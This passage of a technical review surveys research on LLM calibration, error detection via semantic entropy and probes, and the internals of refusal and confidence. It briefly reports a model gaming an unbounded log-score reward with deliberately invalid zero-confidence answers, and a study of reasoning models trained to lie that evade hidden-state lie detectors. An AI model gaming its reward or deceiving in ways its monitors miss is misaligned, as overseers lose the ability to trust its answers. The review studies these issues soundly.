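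The confidence scores were random and carried no information about quality, so this is good evidence that the reward models are biased towards high confidence scores. A reward model that favours "Confidence: 9" may well favour a confident tone too, but this experiment didn't test tone. It also doesn't show that people have the same preference, because the data used to train reward models seldom contain confidence scores.

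Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of models before and after training on human preferences. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later versions gave mostly high ones.

Their calibration results look less consistent, partly because accuracy also changed. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, with an ordinary reward model and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, but accuracy rose in all nine, and that alone can reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy. On school mathematics problems with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 98% before training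 and nearly 100% after. In that case, training improved its mathematics, but its confidence was no better at showing which answers were wrong.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence line, obtains a score r for the response itself, compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores, and uses the stated confidence s, from 0 to 1, to calculate

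final reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

If the average score is 1.0 and a weak response scores 0.6, stating 90% confidence lowers that response's reward to 0.28, while stating 10% raises it to 0.92. On the common-sense questions, answered without reasoning, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary training, 0.12 with the first remedy and 0.05 with the second, with almost the same accuracy. Neither remedy requires knowing which answers are correct. Both rely on the reward model's quality scores, so they can't correct confidence in an error that the reward model also misses.

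### Why imitation and reward have different effects

Confidence can also rise when a program checks answers against the correct ones, so a biased reward model can't be the whole explanation. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers a more general account, which concerns token probabilities.

Suppose a model gets many questions that it can't tell apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. In imitation training, where the model learns to predict example answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, with 70% on A and 30% on B.

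Now suppose the model earns one point for each right answer. If it answers A with probability x, it earns on average

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

which is highest when x is 1. Reward training therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, and the probability of A approaches 100% although A is right only 70% of the time. Xie and colleagues argue that even a slight advantage for one answer can grow into near-certainty through repeated updates. They expect a similar effect from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whatever their actual frequencies.

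This account fits OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training. Xie and colleagues tested it on a newer model by giving Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each kind of further training on the same data. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the answer option. For open questions, they used a yes-or-no version of Kadavath and colleagues' method.

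| Further training | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Imitation training clearly improved calibration, but the evidence that reward training damages it is weaker. Xie and colleagues write in their summary that both reward-based methods made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell with both, and only direct preference optimisation lowered AUROC. They attribute the fall in calibration error to higher accuracy. For reinforcement learning, the two changes are roughly the same size: calibration error fell by 2.8 points and accuracy rose by 2.4. The model had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so much of the damage may already have been done. The experiment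 mainly shows that imitation training can repair calibration after reinforcement learning.

Imitation training made the model's confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. In the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After imitation training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

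Other studies from 2026 agree about imitation but differ about how much harm rewards do:

- *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that imitation training reduced calibration error to about 7% on one set of questions and 4% on another. Reinforcement learning gave accuracy about 3% higher on average but left the model as overconfident as it had been at the start. The models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before they answered, which may itself have pushed the probability of the final answer towards 100%.
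- *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found real deterioration. As accuracy rose during reinforcement learning, confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.
- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users. Despite the title, calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

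Rewards that don't depend on confidence seem to leave models overconfident, and sometimes to make them more overconfident. The size of the effect depends on the starting model and the measure researchers use.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If models are overconfident because their rewards ignore confidence, then a reward that takes it into account should make them less so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the accuracy rule again, this time inside training. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence p, from 0 to 1, after each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

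reward = correct − (p − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 100% earns −1, and a wrong answer at 0% earns 0.

If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward simplifies to

q² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating a confidence p equal to q, the true chance that its answer is right. Its average reward is then q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. Under the ordinary reward, the model would earn 0.6 on average whatever confidence it stated.

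The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no upper limit, so using it in place of the Brier penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small guessing game, where the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. It didn't happen when they used the logarithmic score on ordinary questions. When they rewarded only calibration on ordinary questions, the model became perfectly calibrated but gave no right answers.

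The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had only been pretrained. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the necessary ones, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

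| Model | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, and calibration error fell there for the same reason as in Leng and colleagues' mathematics results. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose. The model trained with the ordinary reward stated between 90% and 100% confidence in almost every answer. With the Brier penalty, it used the whole confidence range, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was only about one point lower. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 (chance) for the ordinary reward, so it had not just learned to state its average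 accuracy every time.

The new training also had the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could have caused the improvement. But when the researchers removed the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the penalty, because the model trained with the ordinary reward also had no practice in stating its confidence.

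These results support the view that overconfidence depends on what the reward measures, not on reinforcement learning itself. They don't contradict the findings of Xie and colleagues, who studied token probabilities rather than stated confidence. A model can give the token "0.6" a probability of nearly 100% when it states its confidence, and that stated confidence can still be well calibrated.

The method still leaves a high calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. On such questions, the model also gave contradictory answers on different runs, each with high confidence, so the confidences added up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.38 without the Brier penalty and 0.09 with it for OLMo-2-7B, but 0.36 and 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. All these models are small, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a leading chatbot.

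This reward also doesn't train a model to abstain. Since q² is never negative, a guess with a low stated confidence always scores at least as much as no answer. A model trained this way would still give a birthday for an unknown person, ideally with a confidence near zero, and the user or the surrounding software would have to decide whether to ignore it.

Later work disagrees about whether accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning both together may improve each. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the two goals require conflicting changes to the model's parameters, so earlier methods that combined them lost accuracy as they gained calibration. It trains the two separately, using the share of right answers among several attempts at a question as a steadier target for confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization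 for Reasoning LLMs* trains them together but changes how much weight each answer gets. It reports accuracy at least as high as that of ordinary reinforcement learning, without its loss of calibration. Damani and colleagues' main experiment lost so little accuracy that the result is consistent with either view.

Developers can also reward abstention directly. Damani and colleagues tried giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to scoring abstention 0 and subtracting 1 for a wrong answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA was the same as with the Brier penalty, but calibration error was 0.31. This reward only trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, because the researchers had to tell the model not to abstain to measure its confidence.

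An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, reward a model for labelling its answers "sure" or "unsure" according to how consistent the answers are. The model answers each question ten times, and "sure" earns the reward if at least five of the ten answers, including the one being labelled, have the same meaning. Otherwise, "unsure" earns it. A model could earn this reward by repeating one wrong answer, so they add a separate reward for correct answers. The method distinguished known from unknown questions better than most alternatives on unfamiliar question sets. However, the share of real Google search questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly fell from 37% to 22% when "unsure" answers were counted as abstentions, as An and Xu do. The model still writes an answer beside the word "unsure", so a user who is willing to check it can use it.

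## Detecting likely errors from repeated answers and internal activity

A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even when other signals from the same model are informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers, and the AUROC of that confidence was 0.55, barely above chance. A measure based on its token probabilities reached 0.70, and a small classifier using its hidden states reached 0.81.

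Detectors can score each answer using token probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers, or hidden states, without needing the model to state a confidence. They flag the answers with the worst scores. AUROC again measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities and "is this true?"

The detector that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model has already produced. It flags an answer if the probability of its first token, or the lowest probability of any token in it, is below a threshold. It raises false alarms when a right answer has several common wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

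How well token scores detect errors depends on which tokens are scored. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a second model to pick out these tokens. On trivia questions, using only these tokens raised the AUROC of the lowest token score from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model.

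Post-training can also push token probabilities towards 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration in one assistant model on several sets of questions. This helps readers interpret the probability as the chance that an answer is right. It should have little effect on AUROC, because rescaling mostly preserves the order of the answers.

Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false method adds a second step in which the model judges whether its own answer is true. In their 2022 experiments, the model usually gave "True" a probability near 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding 20 examples improved its calibration.

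Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. In one example, the model sees five answers to the question "Who was the third US president?": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. It must then judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. Only Jefferson appears twice, which is some evidence against Monroe. The gain was smaller for tasks with long answers, such as writing code.

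A model that checks its own answer uses much the same knowledge that produced it, so it may well repeat the mistake. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. But larger models were better at checking themselves, so the true-or-false method might work better on today's leading models than on the small models used in most of the comparisons below.

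### Disagreement between repeated answers

If a model has no stored answer, it may give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a score in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with sampling at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group.
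3. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where p is the probability of a group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups of 5, 3 and 2. The simpler version gives

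0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03

Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score 1.10, the highest possible for three.

Suppose all ten answers are the same and wrong. There is one group with probability 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. Ten identical right answers would also score 0, so the two cases cannot be distinguished by entropy.

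Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary wrong answers, meaning those that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right form of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The researchers don't expect the method to catch errors that a model learned from false training text or makes through faulty reasoning.

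They tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the true-or-false method and 0.69 for a classifier trained on hidden states. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning also scored 0.69, so the grouping accounts for most of the advantage. The text-only version did about as well as the full one.

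These scores count every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that the method cannot catch. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors must make up a large share of the total. That seems right for the 2023 models they used, but the share may differ in newer ones. In the theoretical example from the previous section, where a model can't do better than 70% on a group of questions, reward training pushes it to give the same answer every time. All ten samples would then agree and the entropy would be 0, even though 30% of the answers would be wrong.

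Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The checker put these in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so the method flagged a correct answer.

### Probes for correctness

A probe avoids the computation needed to generate repeated answers. To build one, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong. They also save the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and token. In a small model such as Gemma 2 2B, this state is a list of 2,304 numbers. They then train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the reply was marked right or wrong. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Once trained, a probe adds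 almost no computation.

Orgad and colleagues compared linear probes with other detectors on trivia, mathematics problems, and sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. The table gives AUROC for two small chat models. The detectors in the first two rows use only the tokens that contain the answer.

| Detector | Mistral 7B: trivia | Mistral 7B: pronouns | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: pronouns | Llama 3 8B: maths |
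|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| "Is this true?" | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer tokens did best every time. A probe at the end of the question still scored between 0.72 and 0.82, even though the model had not yet written anything and the probe could only predict whether the answer would be right.

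Farquhar and colleagues' hidden-state classifier did much worse, but they used the model's final hidden state and only 400 training questions. Orgad and colleagues instead chose the best layer for each token position. They did not include semantic entropy in their main comparison, so we can't tell from these two studies which method is better. The choice of layer and token also mattered in Cacioli's experiment, where six probes on the same model scored between 0.62 and 0.84.

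All these probes were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on. Probes often do much worse on other kinds. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this in 2022, when they trained a model with an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After the model was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story.

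Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better on a new dataset than token probabilities alone, which need no training. The exceptions mostly involved similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals of correctness for different skills rather than one general representation of truth.

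Training on more varied questions helps. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, story completion and Python to the trivia training questions, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75 on the school mathematics problems, which were still absent from training.

### Whether probes detect truth

A probe may have learned something that merely tends to accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained probes on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics. Typical statements are "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, to check that it had learned something more general than the topics it was trained on.

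Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30B, and the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated science facts, accuracy fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. After they retrained the probes on the original statements and on negated statements about companies, the probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated science facts correctly.

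A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, and one that detected truth would have scored about 82%. The actual scores lie between these, so the probes may have partly tracked how well the main words fit together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not".

This matters less for flagging doubtful trivia answers, where any signal that correlates with correctness will work as long as the questions stay similar. Reading a model's beliefs, or catching the model contradicting them, requires a signal that still works when the wording and subject change. The negation test is more relevant to this second use because it used statements that the researchers supplied, not the model's own answers.

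Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, try to remove misleading cues from the training data. If right answers tend to be shorter, for example, an ordinary probe can learn length instead of correctness. They include each answer twice, once labeled "True" and once labeled "False" at the end, and train the probe to detect whether the label is correct. Because each answer appears with both labels, its length alone doesn't reveal whether the label is correct.

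They trained probes on trivia for three models with two to three billion parameters and tested them on two other sets of factual questions. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which covers obscure people and things. The new probes beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, but the ordinary probes did better on the original trivia for two of the three models.

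The new labels don't remove every shortcut. If right answers tend to be short, a probe can still beat chance by learning that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. A linear probe can't easily combine the label and the length like this, but Bhandari and colleagues' main probes were small neural networks, which can. This might partly explain why the networks did better than linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could also come from the new and old probes reading hidden states at different tokens. Their results are good evidence that some signal carries over between sets of factual questions, but weaker evidence that the signal represents truth.

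A probe that predicts success from the question alone might also be measuring how hard the question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the signal depended at least partly on the particular model.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The negation test checks coherence, because a system that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false. Orgad and colleagues' transfer tests bear on uniformity, which requires the same signal to work across subjects. Use requires the model's output to depend on the signal. A probe's accuracy can't establish this, because a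 probe can find information that the model never uses.

Experiments that change hidden states can test whether a model uses the information in them. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, calculated the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it while a model was answering trivia questions. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but only 5% to 7% where it didn't know the answer. The change therefore affects the model's output and doesn't just give it new facts. However, the model normally gives the right answer to questions whose answers it knows, so other disturbances might also return it to that answer.

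Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that models have beliefs. They argue that a system trained only to predict text may still track truth because doing so helps it predict, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced animals that often believe true things. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) uses no probes, instead inferring a degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict replies to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, so they may have something belief-like for a probe to find, though the result doesn't show that existing probes find it.

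### Errors that are consistent and certain

Some wrong answers have a high token probability and hardly vary between samples. The model may have learned something false, which could explain such errors, but Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for them on questions the model could answer correctly.

The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different introductions. One introduction imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and another, which contained spelling mistakes, described two students taking a hard test. When the model now answered incorrectly, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. They counted an error as certain if its certainty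 passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors passed. Mistral 7B Instruct originally answered "Scholastic Inc" when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. After the child's introduction, it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99 and near-zero entropy. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed its answer from hydrogen chloride to hydrogen, with a probability of 0.98.

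Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Two of the six examples the researchers print look defensible. One model changed its term for the number of different species in an area from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the standard term. Another changed its answer for who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. In the follow-up study, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found only one that was essentially right, so such cases probably don't explain the main result.

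In the follow-up, models given ordinary, realistic prompts wrongly answered 4% to 5% of the trivia questions they knew the answers to, and 7% to 11% of such questions from Google searches. Error rates were similar when the prompt told the model to be truthful. Models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. By a rough calculation, they made high-certainty errors on 0.3% to 5% of known questions. The researchers deliberately excluded high-certainty errors about facts the model doesn't know.

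The model's high-certainty errors recurred more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the two introductions on trivia and found that, of the high-certainty errors Llama 3.1 8B made with either one, 27% occurred with both. The overlap was under 4% for randomly chosen groups of its errors. Part of this difference seems to arise because some questions produce similar certainty however they are introduced, since the model's least certain errors also overlapped by 18%. But the most certain errors still recurred more often than the least certain ones.

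Post-training seems to make high-certainty errors more common. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of its chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty on errors was about the same for Gemma 2 27B as for the 9B version. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 made more errors look certain by semantic entropy, as expected, since the samples vary less.

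Detectors based on certainty missed many of these high-certainty errors, partly because the researchers had selected the errors for high certainty. The probe results are more informative. In *HACK*, a linear probe did nearly as well on high-certainty errors as on errors in general, and better than certainty measures or prompts that told the model to reconsider. Giving high-certainty errors more weight in the probe's training improved detection slightly, but many still went undetected.

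Orgad and colleagues had less encouraging results. They asked each trivia question 30 times and trained probes on the model's hidden states to recognise different patterns of answers from a single reply. AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only between 0.59 and 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The probes were therefore much better at detecting scattered guessing than a repeated mistake. The two studies trained their probes for different tasks, and *HACK* considered only questions the model could answer. A probe may be able to detect that a model has departed from an answer it knows, but there may be little for it to detect when the model has learned the wrong answer.

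### Closed systems, long answers and reasoning models

Users of commercial chatbots often see only the text, which limits the detectors they can use.

| Detector | Access it needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None, or one step to find the answer tokens |
| "Is this true?" | Token probabilities, or only text for a plain yes or no | One short prompt, plus more samples in the version that shows them |
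| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or only text in the simpler version | About ten more answers and comparisons of their meaning |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none, after training on marked answers |

A developer could also teach the model to state what repeated sampling would reveal. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted how many were right, and trained Gemma to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77, and using it took only one answer. But accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and the model stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%. Cacioli's original plan had left out questions the model usually got wrong, and this version failed because it gave the model almost no examples of low confidence. The successful version was an improvised second attempt on one small model. (Cacioli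 also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but that figure comes from comparing them with the answer key, which a user wouldn't have.)

Errors in long answers are harder to detect because these answers contain many claims, some right and some wrong. Resampling a whole biography doesn't help much, since one version may describe the person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each answer into separate claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They asked each question three times, calculated the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, and averaged the entropy over that claim's questions.

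They tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. At the time, GPT-4 gave outsiders no token probabilities. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but the test covered only 150 claims, and the method takes a lot of computation. A biography with seven claims, three questions per claim and three answers per question would need 63 additional short answers. A probe could in principle check every name or date as the model writes it. Bhandari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Obeso and colleagues in which probes for such details in long answers carried over from one model to another.

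Repeated sampling takes more computation with reasoning models, because each new sample must repeat the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model writes 4,000 tokens before answering, ten samples take 40,000. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the probability of that answer is close to 100%, so it is of little use for detecting errors.

*Did you lie* tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to lie, and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. When the lying came from training, every detector that used hidden states or token probabilities did much worse. Because lies differ from ordinary errors, a detector could fail on one and still work on the other. But developers who train a detector on one source of false statements would have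 to test it separately on others.

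## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

In Cacioli's experiment, the model's hidden states contained information about whether its answers were wrong, but its stated confidence reflected little of it. To find where such information is lost, researchers change a model's internal numbers and observe how its output changes.

### How to change a hidden state

A model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP block processes the result. Both add their output to the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

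A property such as high confidence can correspond to a *direction*, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in a hidden state. Simhi and colleagues' method of averaging and subtracting hidden states can also find this direction, using high- and low-confidence replies instead of right and wrong answers. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

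### Whether to answer at all

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. The researchers split the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to accompany one recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks information. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers that he plays basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them strongly enough, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

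This suggests how a familiar name can lead a model to invent an answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. His name activated the model's recognition features, which suppressed its default refusal even though it could not recall a paper he had written. The model then produced a plausible answer for someone in his field. When the researchers strongly suppressed the recognition features, the model declined to answer. However, such effects required large changes, and Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

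Recognition features also exist in open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They found features that were active for only one of the two groups by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. One feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another to the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

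Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2B chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. It made the later heads that normally retrieve the facts attend less to the name. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The autoencoder had been trained on the model before post-training, so post-training seems to have linked refusals to a recognition signal that already existed.

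Models also invent answers more easily for some questions than for others. According to *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), models represent some relations between subjects and facts with a simple general scheme, which can supply a plausible answer even for a subject the model has never seen. In four models, relations that fitted this scheme better tended to produce more invented answers about made-up subjects (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84).

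Recognising a name and refusing to answer are separate processes. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction could make it always refuse or never refuse. Steering along a different direction in later layers suppressed refusals without changing familiarity. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that a late direction may control little more than the opening words. Steering made Qwen3-1.7B begin every reply like a refusal, but it went on to decline in only about a third of them. Forcing the opening words without steering led it to decline at the same rate. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left right answers intact.

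Kazei also warns that a probe may be detecting features of the question rather than anything like self-knowledge. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. A probe that predicts refusals should therefore outperform a classifier given only the question's text. Kazei's probe did so by 7 percentage points for Qwen and 16 for Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which could be due to chance.

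In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a different order of events from Anthropic's. They tested ten open models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's score for the most likely token to begin an answer with its score for the most likely token to begin an admission of ignorance. They then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP block to find which ones affected the difference between the two scores. Typically about 5% did. The components that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. On average, the models still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

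Claude refuses by default unless it recognises the name it is asked about, whereas the models Nguyen and colleagues studied first build up a tendency to answer and show doubt only late. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions, since Anthropic studied unfamiliar names and Nguyen and colleagues studied missing information. The components in these models also don't divide neatly into two opposing groups. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the ones that supposedly favour answering, the models answered *more* often. Those components apparently help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as pushing towards an answer.

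### When the model computes its confidence

A model might compute its confidence in an answer only when asked for it, or it might compute it while answering and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. In this kind of model, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so any confidence signal at the line break must have arisen before the model processed the request.

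They found such a signal in several ways:

- **Steering.** Adding a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break moved the stated confidence up or down. It worked best in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it did nothing.
- **Restoring.** When the researchers overwrote the answer with average values, confidence fell to the lowest level. Putting back the original hidden state at the line break alone recovered part of it.
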